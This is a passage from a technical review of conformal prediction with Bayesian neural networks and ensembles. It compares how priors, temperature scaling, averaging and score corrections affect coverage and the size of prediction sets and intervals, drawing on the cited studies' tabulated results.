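The formal condition on the prior is easy to meet, because a classifier's output layer gives every label some probability. Finding a prior that describes real data is much harder. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues note that people rarely have beliefs about quantities as high-dimensional as network weights. The usual choice is the Gaussian prior that corresponds to weight decay, mostly for convenience. In 2020, Florian Wenzel and colleagues drew networks from a standard Gaussian prior over the weights of an image classifier. Each network gave nearly the same class probabilities to every image. Nobody expects real images to share the same class probabilities, so minimising the average set size under this prior is little guarantee of small sets on real images. However, Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and found that predictions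 changed little across several priors and prior widths.

Another limitation is that the theorem concerns the exact posterior predictive, which neither deep ensembles nor stochastic-gradient sampling reproduces. This does not harm coverage in split conformal prediction. For full conformal prediction, Fong and Holmes warn that coverage holds only up to sampling error, and that the reweighting may break down if one new example changes the posterior a lot. They did not investigate variational posteriors. Deliu and Liseo mention that the shortcut degenerates for one-nearest-neighbour models and noiseless Gaussian processes, which reproduce their training data exactly. Large networks can come close to reproducing theirs, and five ensemble members leave very little to reweight, so split conformal prediction is the realistic version for neural networks.

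The most direct evidence against the standard Bayesian network is the cold posterior effect, which Wenzel and colleagues named in the same 2020 paper. They sampled from

p_T(w | D) ∝ exp(−U(w)/T), with U(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w).

At T = 1 the tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior. Lowering T sharpens it, and as T approaches zero it shrinks to the single most probable setting of the weights. This temperature acts on the distribution over weights, while temperature scaling acts on a network's outputs. On image and text classification, the posterior at T = 1 predicted worse than an ordinary trained network, and posteriors with T well below 1 predicted better than both. Since the prediction at T = 1 is the best possible under a correct model, an improvement from sharpening means that the prior, the likelihood or the sampling is wrong.

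Researchers disagree about which it is. Wenzel and colleagues suspected the Gaussian prior. In 2020, Laurence Aitchison instead attributed the effect to how benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 were made. Their makers kept only images whose label was clear to several people, so each label carries more evidence than the model assumes. If S labellers had to agree, the probability of the label enters the likelihood S times, which acts much like a temperature of 1/S. Izmailov and colleagues found little sign of the effect once they turned off data augmentation. Augmentation randomly crops and flips training images, which makes it unclear how many observations one image should count as.

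In 2021, Lorenzo Noci and colleagues tested all three explanations of the cold posterior effect. They found that artificial curation, augmentation and a bad prior could each produce it alone. The effect also appeared without augmentation, and it did not appear on a dataset that really was curated. They concluded that a single cause, and so a single fix, was unlikely. That seems the most reasonable reading, since the competing experiments used different data and samplers.

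A conformal user can tune T on data outside the calibration set, and coverage still holds. But the theorem no longer justifies the score, so we have to judge it, like any other score, by the size of its prediction sets.

### What a wrong model costs

When the model is wrong, conformal Bayes keeps its coverage but may lose its efficiency. In the diabetes experiment, Fong and Holmes also tried a prior that made the noise in the outcome far too small. The coverage of the plain Bayesian intervals fell from 80.6% to 56.3%, while the conformal intervals stayed at 80.9% coverage and the same width. The model assumes the same noise level for every patient, so the bad prior presumably rescaled the scores without much changing their order.

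Models can also be too cautious. On a breast cancer dataset, with the same 80% target, the Bayesian sets covered 99.0% of cases and averaged 1.06 labels. The conformal sets covered 81.2% and averaged 0.81 labels, so at least 19% of them were empty. An empty set is little help in diagnosing a tumour, and it occurs here because the coverage target is far below the model's accuracy.

Errors that change the order of the scores do more harm, because they can widen the conformal intervals. Deliu and Liseo simulated 20 observations, each counting successes in 20 trials with a success probability of 0.7, and varied the prior on that probability. The coverage of the plain Bayesian intervals fell below the 90% target when the prior was strong and wrong. The coverage of the conformal intervals, which used the distance from the posterior predictive mean as the score, never fell below the target. These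 intervals were narrowest when the prior mean was near 0.7 and widened as it moved away. Similarly, Hoff found that in the regression example, a prior variance four times too small left coverage exact but made the intervals wider than the standard ones when the true coefficients were large.

### Two repairs

One response to a doubtful model is to use several. Bhagwat, Jiang and Kong (2025), in *CBMA*, short for conformal Bayesian model averaging, combine the posterior predictive densities of K candidate models:

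score of example i = Σₖ p(Mₖ | D⁺) · p(yᵢ | xᵢ, Mₖ, D⁺)

Here D⁺ is the data with the candidate answer added, and p(Mₖ | D⁺) is the posterior probability of model k. Higher values mean a better fit. Because the weights also use the candidate answer, the scores stay exchangeable, so the coverage guarantee holds without a separate calibration set. Bhagwat and colleagues prove that if the true model is among those being averaged, the expected size of the prediction sets approaches the size the true model would give as the data grow. If it is not, the weight moves to the model closest to the truth.

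In a simulation with eleven regression models, none of which was the true model, the CBMA intervals were shorter on average than those of any single model. With 150 houses from the California housing data and four regressions on two variables each, CBMA again had the shortest intervals at about the target coverage. These models are tiny, and CBMA would be hard to apply to neural networks because its weights require the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over the whole prior. This is very hard to compute for a neural network and depends directly on the prior, which is itself in doubt. As the amount of data grows, CBMA also gradually settles on one model, while a deep ensemble keeps giving its members equal weight.

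Ashouritaklimi and colleagues avoid priors on weights altogether. Their method, RoBAS (robust Bayes-assisted shrinkage), takes any trained predictor f and puts a small Bayesian model on its residuals, r = y − f(x). If the predictor is unbiased, the absolute residual |r| is a good score. If its errors lean in one direction, it is better to subtract their mean r̄ first and use |r − r̄|, but with few calibration points the estimate of r̄ is noisy. The simpler version of RoBAS moves between the two:

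score = |r − a·r̄|, with a = max(0, 1 − σ²/(n·r̄²))

where σ² is the variance of the n residuals. With ten blood-pressure residuals whose variance is 4, a mean of 0.5 mmHg could easily be chance. The formula gives a = 0 and leaves the residuals alone. A mean of 3 mmHg gives a = 0.96 and removes almost all of the bias. A fuller version puts a heavy-tailed prior on the mean residual. This prior favours values near zero but gives way when the data clearly disagree, whereas an ordinary normal prior keeps pulling towards zero.

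The task was to predict age from photographs of faces, using scores from a random forest trained on people aged 18 to 50. In one setting, the calibration and test photographs showed people in the same age range, and in the other they showed people over 50. Calibration and test data matched in both settings, so the coverage guarantee held. The table gives average interval widths with ten calibration points and a 90% target.

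| Score | Ages 18–50 | Over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute residual | 3.39 | 7.86 |
| Residual minus mean | 3.63 | 2.92 |
| Bayesian, normal prior | 3.45 | 5.02 |
| RoBAS, simpler version | 3.50 | 2.90 |
| RoBAS, heavy-tailed prior | 3.44 | 2.86 |

The normal prior made the intervals for older people much wider than necessary, and RoBAS fixed this. But most of the improvement over the absolute residual comes from subtracting the mean, which needs no Bayesian model. On the familiar age range, RoBAS intervals were about 5% narrower than those from subtracting the mean alone, and with 50 calibration points the difference disappeared. RoBAS also gives nearly the same width to every input, so it doesn't use the input-by-input uncertainty that ensembles and Bayesian neural networks are meant to provide.

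## Classification: prediction sets from averaged probabilities

A single network, an ensemble and a Bayesian neural network each give the conformal procedure one probability per label. For an ensemble or a Bayesian neural network, that probability is the average over several networks, p̄(y | x). The usual classification scores depend only on these probabilities, so any gain from the extra networks must come from the averaging.

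### Scores from averaged probabilities

The THR score is 1 − p̄(y | x). For the other common scores, sort the labels from most to least probable and let r be the rank of label y. Then

APS(x, y) = (total probability of the labels ranked above y) + u · p̄(y | x)

RAPS(x, y) = APS(x, y) + λ · max(0, r − k)

Yaniv Romano, Matteo Sesia and Emmanuel Candès introduced APS in 2020. The number u is a random draw between 0 and 1. If u is fixed at 1 instead, the score is a plain running total. The random version includes a borderline label only some of the time, which brings coverage down to exactly the target.

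Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* that, with the true probabilities, APS would return the smallest sets with conditional coverage and THR the smallest with marginal coverage. In practice, APS sets are often large, because a network with a thousand classes spreads a little probability over hundreds of labels and the running total rises slowly. Anastasios Angelopoulos and three co-authors added the RAPS penalty later in 2020 to keep these unlikely labels out of the sets. With λ = 0.05 and k = 2, the penalty adds 0.15 to the fifth-ranked label's score.

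In the earlier example, two networks give three labels the probabilities (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) and (0.05, 0.94, 0.01). A THR threshold of 0.6 keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.4. Each network alone returns only its most probable label, but their average, (0.50, 0.49, 0.01), returns the first two labels.

APS behaves similarly. With a threshold of 0.97, APS always includes the first network's first label, and it includes the second when 0.95 + 0.04u is at most 0.97, which is half the time, so the set averages 1.5 labels. With the averaged probabilities, APS includes the second label 96% of the time, so the set averages 1.96 labels.

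The example holds the threshold fixed, but in practice each model gets its own. If averaging makes most inputs look less certain, the THR threshold rises to compensate. Averaging shrinks the sets overall only if it moves true labels ahead of wrong ones when labels from all inputs are ranked together.

### Why better calibration can mean larger sets

That ordering is also why calibrated probabilities and small sets are different goals. Applying the same strictly increasing function to every score can ruin calibration but leaves the sets unchanged. Temperature scaling improves calibration but can reorder scores between inputs, which can change the sets.

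A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose there are five labels, and one image has practically all its probability split evenly between two of them. Those two labels stay at 0.50 after scaling. A second image has 0.60 on one label and 0.10 on each of the others, and its top label drops to 0.38. The second image's top label therefore has a better THR score than the first image's two labels before scaling, but a worse one afterwards.

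In *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, Dabah and Tirer (2024) measured how temperature scaling affects set sizes. They fitted each network's temperature on 10% of the validation images, computed the conformal threshold on another 10%, and repeated this over 100 random splits. The table gives average set sizes at 90% coverage, before and after scaling.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy | Temperature | THR | APS | RAPS |
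|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 78.3% | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 2.71 → 4.30 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 74.4% | 1.02 | 2.73 → 2.76 | 9.6 → 11.3 | 4.70 → 4.88 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 80.9% | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 2.88 → 4.96 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 76.1% | 1.47 | 2.13 → 2.06 | 4.26 → 6.51 | 2.98 → 4.27 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 0.98 → 1.05 |
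| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 1.80 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 1.03 → 1.11 | 0.94 → 1.05 |

Temperature scaling barely changed the THR sets and enlarged the APS and RAPS sets for every network. The growth was spread over many images rather than caused by a few extreme ones. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, about a third of the sets grew, about half stayed the same size, and the few that shrank changed by less than those that grew.

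Dabah and Tirer prove that a temperature above 1 lowers the running total of the top labels' probabilities for any image whose probabilities are not already uniform, so the APS threshold falls. The sets still grow, they argue, because the threshold comes from hard images, whose probabilities are already spread out and change less with softening than those of an ordinary confident image. The threshold therefore falls less than the ordinary image's running total, and that image needs more labels to reach it.

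An invented case with ten labels shows the effect. The threshold comes from a hard image with probabilities 0.30, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 and five of 0.02. Its true label ranks fifth, so the threshold is the sum of the top five probabilities, 0.90. An easy image has 0.91 on one label and 0.01 on each of the rest, so its set almost always has one label. At a temperature of 2, the threshold falls to 0.75, while the easy image's top probability falls to 0.51 and the others rise to 0.05 each. The easy image now needs five or six labels to reach the threshold. Dabah and Tirer prove this argument only for small steps away from a hard image, so it explains a general tendency, and some sets do shrink.

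Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, reached the same conclusion with six calibration methods on a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-100. All six lowered the calibration error and enlarged the APS and RAPS sets. Temperature scaling cut the error from 8.8% to 3.6% but increased the average APS set at 90% coverage from 4.91 labels to 6.69. Label smoothing and mixup, which soften probabilities during training, more than doubled the average APS set, to 11.9 and 12.5 labels.

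Sharpening had the opposite effect. For a VGG16 network on ImageNet, lowering the temperature from 1.3 to 0.5 cut the average APS set from about 20 labels to 5. But at temperatures below about 0.2, the computer rounds the smallest probabilities to zero, and Xi and colleagues found that the sets grew again and their coverage exceeded the target. They also prove that an upper bound on the expected set size falls with the temperature. A falling bound does not guarantee that the size itself falls, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem that sharpening shrinks the sets.

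Overconfident networks give small APS sets partly because those sets cover some classes badly. Dabah and Tirer averaged the coverage gap over the 5% of classes whose coverage was furthest from 90%. Temperature scaling narrowed this gap for APS from 12.6 to 9.0 points with the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, and from 16.0 to 13.8 points with the ResNet-152 on ImageNet. For THR, the gaps were larger (13.9 and 23.1 points before scaling) and showed no consistent change.

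Dabah and Tirer therefore recommend using one temperature for the probabilities shown to the user and another for the conformal score, with the second chosen according to whether small sets or even coverage matters more.

*Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports an exception to this pattern. On a task with seven classes, temperature scaling slightly reduced the median size of the APS and RAPS sets, to about 2.3 labels. Coverage was above the target for both scores. With only seven labels, there is no long tail of unlikely labels to add to the sets.

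### What averaging adds to softening

Averaging also softens probabilities. If that were its only effect, an ensemble should behave like a single network with a raised temperature, producing nearly the same THR sets, larger APS sets, and more even coverage across classes.

Averaging can also change the ranking of labels within an image, which temperature scaling never does. If one network ranks the true label twentieth, an APS set built from its probabilities must include the nineteen labels above it to cover it, whatever the temperature. If four other networks rank that label second or third, the average can lift it near the top. Averaging also softens predictions mainly on images where the members disagree. The sets shrink if these two effects remove more labels than softening adds.

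There is no reason for a plain average to strike the right balance. How much the members disagree depends on the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and other settings that people choose for accuracy. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, adjust the disagreement after training with two constants instead of one. Let fₘ(x) be the raw outputs (logits) of member m and f̄(x) their mean over the M members. The corrected prediction is

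p̄(x) = (1/M) Σₘ softmax( [(1 − c₂) f̄(x) + c₂ fₘ(x)] / c₁ )

The constant c₁ is an ordinary temperature, applied to each member before averaging. The constant c₂ stretches or shrinks the members' distance from their mean. JUCAL tries a grid of values for both constants and keeps the pair with the lowest log loss on held-out data. The search takes a few minutes on an ordinary processor.

Suppose there are two classes, and two members have logits of 1 and 5 for an image. Their averaged probability is 0.86. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3, the logits become −3 and 9, and the average falls to 0.52. If both members have a logit of 3 for another image, its averaged probability stays at 0.95. A single temperature that lowered the first image's probability would also lower the second's.

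Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on ensembles of fine-tuned language models, including versions of BERT, GPT-2 and T5, for six text classification tasks. Each task had a full and a reduced training set. They built ensembles of 5 and 50 models by repeatedly adding whichever model most improved the log loss on validation data. The coverage target was 99%, or 99.9% for one very easy task.

Fitting one temperature after averaging, the order that Rahaman and Thiery recommend for calibration, improved the log loss but rarely the set size. Scaling each member before averaging produced smaller sets, and JUCAL reduced set size by up to 20%. In 22 of 24 experiments, JUCAL did better on coverage and set size together than APS sets from the plain average or from the average with one temperature. On most datasets, five models with JUCAL also had smaller sets and lower log loss than fifty temperature-scaled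 models, with about a tenth of the computation at prediction time.

This is good evidence that plain averaging does not use all the information in the members' predictions. It is weaker evidence that ensembling itself helps, because the methods used as benchmarks were also ensembles. The members differed in architecture and size, so they probably disagreed in more useful ways than copies of one network trained from different random starts. The gains come at very high coverage, where set sizes depend on the few hardest inputs.

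### Against a single network

An ensemble may produce smaller prediction sets than a single network just because it is more accurate, and Dabah and Tirer's networks give a rough idea of how large this effect is. On ImageNet, the ResNet-152 is four points more accurate than the DenseNet-121, and its average THR set is 0.8 labels smaller. On CIFAR-100, the network that is five points more accurate has THR sets half a label smaller. An ensemble that gains several points of accuracy should therefore shrink THR sets even if its uncertainty estimates are no better than a single network's. The effect on APS sets is less predictable. On CIFAR-100, the more accurate network has larger APS sets, with 5.31 labels against 4.26.

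Boman's *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) makes the same point about comparisons between papers and proposes tying the allowed error rate to the model's own. One option is to compare set sizes at half the model's error rate, which means 88% coverage for a model with 76% accuracy and 90% for one with 80%. Another is to average the set size over all error rates from near zero up to the model's own. Boman calls this approach only a partial remedy. It is useful for judging a score function, but someone who needs 90% coverage has to compare models at 90%. That person benefits from smaller sets whether they come from higher accuracy or better uncertainty estimates.

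Few studies compare the set sizes of an ensemble or Bayesian network with those of a single network at equal coverage and also report the accuracy of each. The cleanest comparison is by Xi and colleagues, who tested six calibration methods. One was Bayesian, the version of the Laplace approximation by Daxberger and colleagues. The network was 77% accurate with and without the Laplace approximation, so accuracy cannot explain any difference in set size.

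| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 | Calibration error | APS, 90% | RAPS, 90% | APS, 95% | RAPS, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, untuned | 8.8% | 4.91 | 2.56 | 11.1 | 6.95 |
| Single network, temperature-scaled | 3.6% | 6.69 | 3.58 | 12.8 | 10.4 |
| Bayesian | 4.3% | 7.55 | 6.46 | 15.6 | 9.34 |

The Bayesian network had larger sets than the untuned network in all four columns, and larger sets than the temperature-scaled network in every column except RAPS at 95%. If a network's accuracy stays the same after averaging, most of its class rankings have probably stayed the same too, in which case the Bayesian step does little more than soften the probabilities.

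This result doesn't necessarily extend to deep ensembles, which usually improve accuracy, or to THR, for which Xi and colleagues found no clear relation between calibration and set size. In a CIFAR-10 study by Scemama and Kapusta, an ensemble reduced the average THR set size from 2.12 labels to 1.72.

Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (*Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction*, 2024) tested a Bayesian network on a much harder problem, classifying 114 skin conditions in the Fitzpatrick collection of 16,577 clinical photographs. They put a Gaussian prior on the last-layer weights of an EfficientNet, trained it with variational inference, and averaged the probabilities over 100 posterior samples.

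A credible set adds the most probable labels until their averaged probabilities total 90%. These sets contained the true condition less than 90% of the time. Applying the conformal procedure to the same averaged probabilities, with the APS score, restored the coverage.

They wanted prediction sets that suit a decision, so they judged the sets by a loss as well as by size. One loss adds a penalty for each label. Another counts how many disease families a set spans, since a doctor can do more with a set of five malignant conditions than with a mixture of malignant and harmless ones. The credible sets had a higher average loss than the conformal ones, and conformal methods designed around the loss lowered it further with both the Bayesian and the ordinary network. The comparison lists no accuracy for the Bayesian network. The ordinary network was right 37% of the time, and its APS sets averaged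 42 of the 114 labels. Accuracy this low probably limits the sets more than the quality of the probabilities does.

One network can also supply predictions to average. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (2025) runs a trained classifier on several altered copies of each image and learns how to combine the outputs before computing RAPS scores. The sets shrink, and at 95% coverage they shrink more as the number of copies grows. This requires several passes at prediction time but no extra training, so it is a harder baseline for an ensemble to beat than a single pass through one network.

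### Correcting the scores of one network

If softening harms APS sets and log loss is the wrong target, the simplest fix is to choose the temperature for the sets directly. Xi and colleagues propose ConfTS (conformal temperature scaling), which picks the temperature that minimises the gap between the conformal threshold and the scores of the true labels. They report smaller APS and RAPS sets for image and text classifiers, with no more computation than ordinary temperature scaling.

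*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* goes further and adds information that the probabilities lack. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, keeps only the differences between them and discards their overall level. The proposed correction recovers that level as the energy of the input, here with its sign reversed:

E(x) = log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x))

It then multiplies the APS, RAPS or other score by a smooth, positive function of E(x) that is close to E(x) when E(x) is large. This gives the same sets as dividing the threshold by that factor, so each input in effect has its own threshold, which is stricter when E(x) is larger.

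Two CIFAR-100 images show why this might help. A ResNet-56 gave them top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.998, which any score based on probabilities would treat almost alike. The top label was correct for the first image, but the true label ranked 27th for the second. Their energies were 32.5 and 14.1, so the effective threshold for the second image was about 2.3 times as high.

The average set sizes for the same network, with and without the correction, were:

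| Coverage target | APS | APS with energy | RAPS | RAPS with energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.17 | 3.16 | 3.13 | 3.13 |
| 95% | 6.91 | 6.49 | 8.17 | 6.18 |
| 97.5% | 13.29 | 11.48 | 16.38 | 11.34 |
| 99% | 25.79 | 22.90 | 30.88 | 23.63 |

The correction has no effect at 90% coverage. At 95% and above, it shrinks the RAPS sets by about a quarter and the APS sets by 6% to 14%. Sets from SAPS, which uses only the top probability and adds a fixed penalty for each further rank, also stay the same size at 90% and shrink from 7.47 to 5.94 labels at 95%. All these gains come from a single network, so higher accuracy does not explain them.

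The theoretical case for energy is less secure. *Softmax is not Enough* treats energy as a measure of how familiar an input is, arguing that it is proportional to the log of a data density implied by the model. But adding the same number to all the logits of one image changes its energy without changing its probabilities, and therefore without changing the training loss. Ordinary training therefore doesn't determine what a given energy level means, and the usefulness of energy as a signal of difficulty should be checked for each network.

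The correction adds almost no computation because the logits come from the same single pass that produces the probabilities. An ensemble meant to shrink RAPS sets at 95% coverage should have to beat this rescaled score as well as the plain one.

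## Regression: intervals scaled by predicted spread

The energy correction in classification makes a score depend on how difficult the input is. Regression has had a similar correction since 2002, when Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues proposed dividing each residual by an estimate of its likely size.

The plain absolute residual, |y − f(x)|, gives every input the same interval, f(x) ± q, where q is the conformal threshold. The normalised residual score divides by a predicted spread σ(x), which an ensemble or a Bayesian neural network can supply:

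s(x, y) = |y − f(x)| / σ(x)

The interval becomes f(x) ± q·σ(x), so it is wide where the model predicts a large spread and narrow elsewhere.

Suppose the errors in predicting a fall in blood pressure are normal, with a standard deviation of 2 mmHg for half the patients and 6 mmHg for the rest. The plain score needs ±7.7 mmHg to reach 90% coverage overall. This interval covers nearly all the predictable patients but only 80% of the others. If σ(x) equals the true standard deviation, the scaled intervals are ±3.3 and ±9.9 mmHg. Coverage is then 90% in both groups, and the average half-width falls from 7.7 to 6.6 mmHg.

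If a model's predicted spread σ is ten times too small everywhere, the conformal threshold becomes ten times larger and the intervals stay the same. Only the ratio between σ on hard inputs and σ on easy ones matters.

### When the spread leaves out noise

The variance of an ensemble's combined prediction has a noise part and a disagreement part. Some methods scale intervals by the disagreement alone, which can badly distort their widths. Suppose noise has a standard deviation of 4 mmHg for every patient and causes all the error. The members' predictions differ by 0.1 mmHg for half the patients and by 1 mmHg for the other half. To reach 90% coverage overall, the threshold on the ratio of error to disagreement has to be about 51. The intervals are then ±5.1 mmHg for the first half, with 80% coverage, and ±51 mmHg for the second half, with 100% coverage. Using the plain residual as the score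 would give every patient an interval of ±6.6 mmHg, with 90% coverage in both halves.

The same problem is worse when disagreement is near zero, because dividing by a tiny σ turns an ordinary error into a very large score. If fewer than one in ten calibration examples have such scores, the threshold for 90% coverage hardly changes, but new inputs with a tiny σ get intervals far too narrow to contain the true value. If more than one in ten have them, the threshold also becomes very large.

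One remedy is to add a constant to the denominator:

s(x, y) = |y − f(x)| / (σ(x) + β)

With β = 4 mmHg, the two groups in the example get intervals of about ±6.0 and ±7.3 mmHg, with coverage of 87% and 93%. A very large β makes the width nearly constant, as with the plain residual. Pathik (2026), in *Data-Driven Modeling of Molten Chloride Corrosion Using Static Test Data*, sets β to the median disagreement among four tree-based models. An input on which all four agree exactly then gets the narrowest possible interval, half as wide as that of an input with median disagreement.

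*Randomized neural operator for parametric PDEs* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses twenty networks to predict the solutions of four physical equations. It scales the intervals by the networks' disagreement alone, with a floor of 10⁻⁸ that only prevents division by zero. Coverage was between 94.7% and 95.5% at a 95% target. Disagreement suits this setting because the true answers are numerical solutions with no measurement noise. However, all twenty networks share one compression of the inputs and outputs, so their disagreement misses any error the compression causes. Coverage is also averaged over all grid points, so it could be close to the target even if the networks agree on a wrong value at some points.

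### Learning the two ends of the interval

An ensemble is not the only way to get intervals of varying width. Quantile regression trains one network with two outputs, one for each end of the interval. For a 90% interval, the lower output should exceed 5% of outcomes and the upper output 95%. Training uses the pinball loss, which for a quantile τ and a prediction t is

τ·(y − t) if y is above t, and (1 − τ)·(t − y) if it is below.

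At τ = 0.95, an outcome 1 mmHg above the prediction adds 19 times as much to the loss as an outcome 1 mmHg below it. Training therefore raises the upper output until only about 5% of outcomes exceed it.

The trained ends l(x) and u(x) come with no guarantee. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, added a conformal step with the score

s(x, y) = max( l(x) − y, y − u(x) ).

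The score is positive when the outcome falls outside the interval and negative when it falls inside. If the network predicts 6 to 14 mmHg, an outcome of 15 scores 1 and an outcome of 10 scores −4. A threshold of 0.8 moves both ends of every interval outwards by 0.8 mmHg, and a negative threshold moves them inwards. The widths vary because the network's own intervals vary. The two ends can lie at different distances from a central prediction, which is useful for skewed outcomes.

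Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, compared Romano and colleagues' method with one from Kivaranovic and colleagues. They proved that both are efficient in large samples under some extra assumptions, and found that Romano and colleagues' method typically gives tighter intervals in finite samples. That method is the natural single-network baseline for ensembles in regression.

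### Ten datasets, before and after calibration

Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021), in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, tested several kinds of prediction interval on ten tabular datasets with a 90% coverage target. They repeated the experiments over 50 random splits, holding out a fifth of the data for testing each time. The networks had one hidden layer of 64 units. The deep ensemble had five members, each with a mean and a variance output. The dropout ensemble averaged 50 passes through one network and measured only the disagreement between passes. The uncalibrated models were trained on all the training data, while the calibrated models were trained on half of it, with the other half used for calibration.

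The table gives the intervals' coverage before the conformal step and their width after it, in standard deviations of the outcome.

| Dataset (examples) | Dropout coverage before | Ensemble coverage before | Single network, constant width | Ensemble width | Quantile regression width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete (1,030) | 58.0% | 92.8% | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Naval (11,934) | 96.2% | 99.5% | 0.37 | 1.51 | 0.37 |
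| Turbine (9,568) | 35.2% | 94.0% | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Puma32H (8,192) | 67.1% | 94.8% | 1.14 | 1.62 | 1.08 |
| Residential (372) | 87.2% | 95.9% | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Crime (1,994) | 54.6% | 94.0% | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.70 |
| Facebook (40,949) | 80.2% | 96.0% | 0.44 | unusable | 0.29 |
| Blog (52,397) | 61.2% | 95.9% | 0.58 | unusable | 0.27 |
| Traffic (135) | 46.7% | 88.4% | 2.72 | 2.57 | 2.94 |
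| Star (2,161) | 30.9% | 90.1% | 3.10 | 3.03 | 3.10 |

Before the conformal step, the dropout intervals covered as little as 31% of outcomes because their spread omits noise. The ensemble's members also predict a variance, and its intervals mostly covered too many outcomes. After the conformal step, coverage averaged over 50 splits was between 89.3% and 90.9% for the ensemble and between 89.7% and 91.3% for dropout. On the traffic data, with about 54 calibration examples, the ensemble's coverage in a single split typically differed from its average by seven or eight percentage points.

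The calibrated ensemble gave narrower intervals than the constant-width network on five of the eight datasets with usable widths. The gain was 18% on the crime data and between 2% and 8% on the other four. On the naval data, the ensemble's intervals were four times as wide, probably more because of its poor predictions than its spread. It explained 74% of the variance in the outcome, against 99% for the single network. Adversarial training is a more likely cause of the poor predictions than the variance output, because a dropout network with the same kind of variance output did as well as the single network. Dewolf and colleagues used adversarial training, which adds slightly perturbed copies of the training inputs, only for the deep ensemble.

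The Facebook and blog datasets record how many comments posts receive, and the outcomes are extremely skewed because most posts get few comments and a handful get a great many. The ensemble's average widths on these datasets were about a hundred times those of other models and datasets, and Dewolf and colleagues left them out as nonsensical. The conformal step brought coverage to 90% but could not fix the widths, because it applies one correction to all inputs and the model predicts an enormous variance for only a few of them. When Dewolf and colleagues removed the variance output, the widths became reasonable, but the uncalibrated intervals again covered too little. They also suggest that a huge interval may be appropriate for an outlier about which the model has almost no information. Quantile regression reached 90% coverage on both datasets with the narrowest intervals, though it may have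 done so by missing the most extreme posts.

Calibration also leaves less data for training. On the concrete data, the uncalibrated ensemble covered 92.8% with an average width of 1.19. The calibrated one covered 89.3% with a width of 1.32, because each of its members had trained on half as many examples. Across all methods, training on three quarters of the data instead of half reduced the average width by 7% and did not noticeably change coverage. Calibrating on the training data itself made coverage fall sharply for some models.

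### A Laplace spread as the scale

An ensemble changes the point prediction and the spread together, so it's hard to tell which one narrows the intervals. Tailor, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence*, include a cleaner test. They kept the trained network fixed and divided its residuals by a spread from the Laplace approximation, the Gaussian fitted around the trained weights. The score is

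s(x, y) = |y − f(x)| / √(1 + h(x)), with h(x) = φ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, and H is an approximate Hessian of the training loss. The leverage h(x) is large for inputs unlike the training data. The 1 in √(1 + h(x)) stabilises the scale, which is 1.01 for an input with h = 0.02 and 2 for one with h = 3. If most inputs resemble the training data, the interval widths hardly vary. The scale also does not reflect differences in noise between inputs.

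Tailor and colleagues used networks with 50 units per layer on standard regression datasets, and used half of the training data for calibration when a method needed it. Without a conformal step, the Laplace intervals covered too little in some cases and too much in others. At a 90% target, they covered 85.4% on a protein dataset and 97.5% on facebook_2, another set of Facebook comment counts. At a 99% target, they covered too little on all six datasets in the main comparison, including facebook_2, where coverage was 98.7%.

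The facebook_2 result shows that a normal distribution fits these outcomes poorly. A normal interval becomes 1.57 times as wide when coverage rises from 90% to 99%, but the conformal intervals from plain residuals had to become more than nine times as wide, growing from 16.4 to 152.7. The Laplace intervals, at 66.1 and 103.5, were therefore about four times as wide as necessary at 90% and still too narrow at 99%.

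The next table gives average interval widths for conformal methods, all of which came close to the target coverage. "Second network" means the scale comes from an extra network trained to predict the first network's absolute errors.

| Conformal score | Yacht, 90% | Yacht, 99% | Protein, 90% | Protein, 99% | facebook_2, 90% | facebook_2, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain residual | 2.55 | 10.02 | 13.04 | 26.18 | 16.4 | 152.7 |
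| Laplace spread | 2.27 | 7.22 | 12.43 | 24.03 | 16.3 | 118.5 |
| Second network | 2.53 | 9.67 | 12.65 | 26.97 | 15.1 | 102.3 |
| Quantile regression | 4.09 | 18.65 | 13.54 | 18.24 | 17.6 | 30.9 |

Scaling by the Laplace spread narrowed the protein intervals by about 5% at 90% coverage, from 13.04 to 12.43. Across the six datasets, it narrowed intervals by 1% to 11% at the usual 90% level and by 4% to 32% at 99%, where the few inputs with the largest errors set the threshold. Accuracy cannot explain these gains, because the two scores use the same network. On facebook_2, scaling by the second network worked better than scaling by the Laplace spread, perhaps because the second network can learn where the noise is large.

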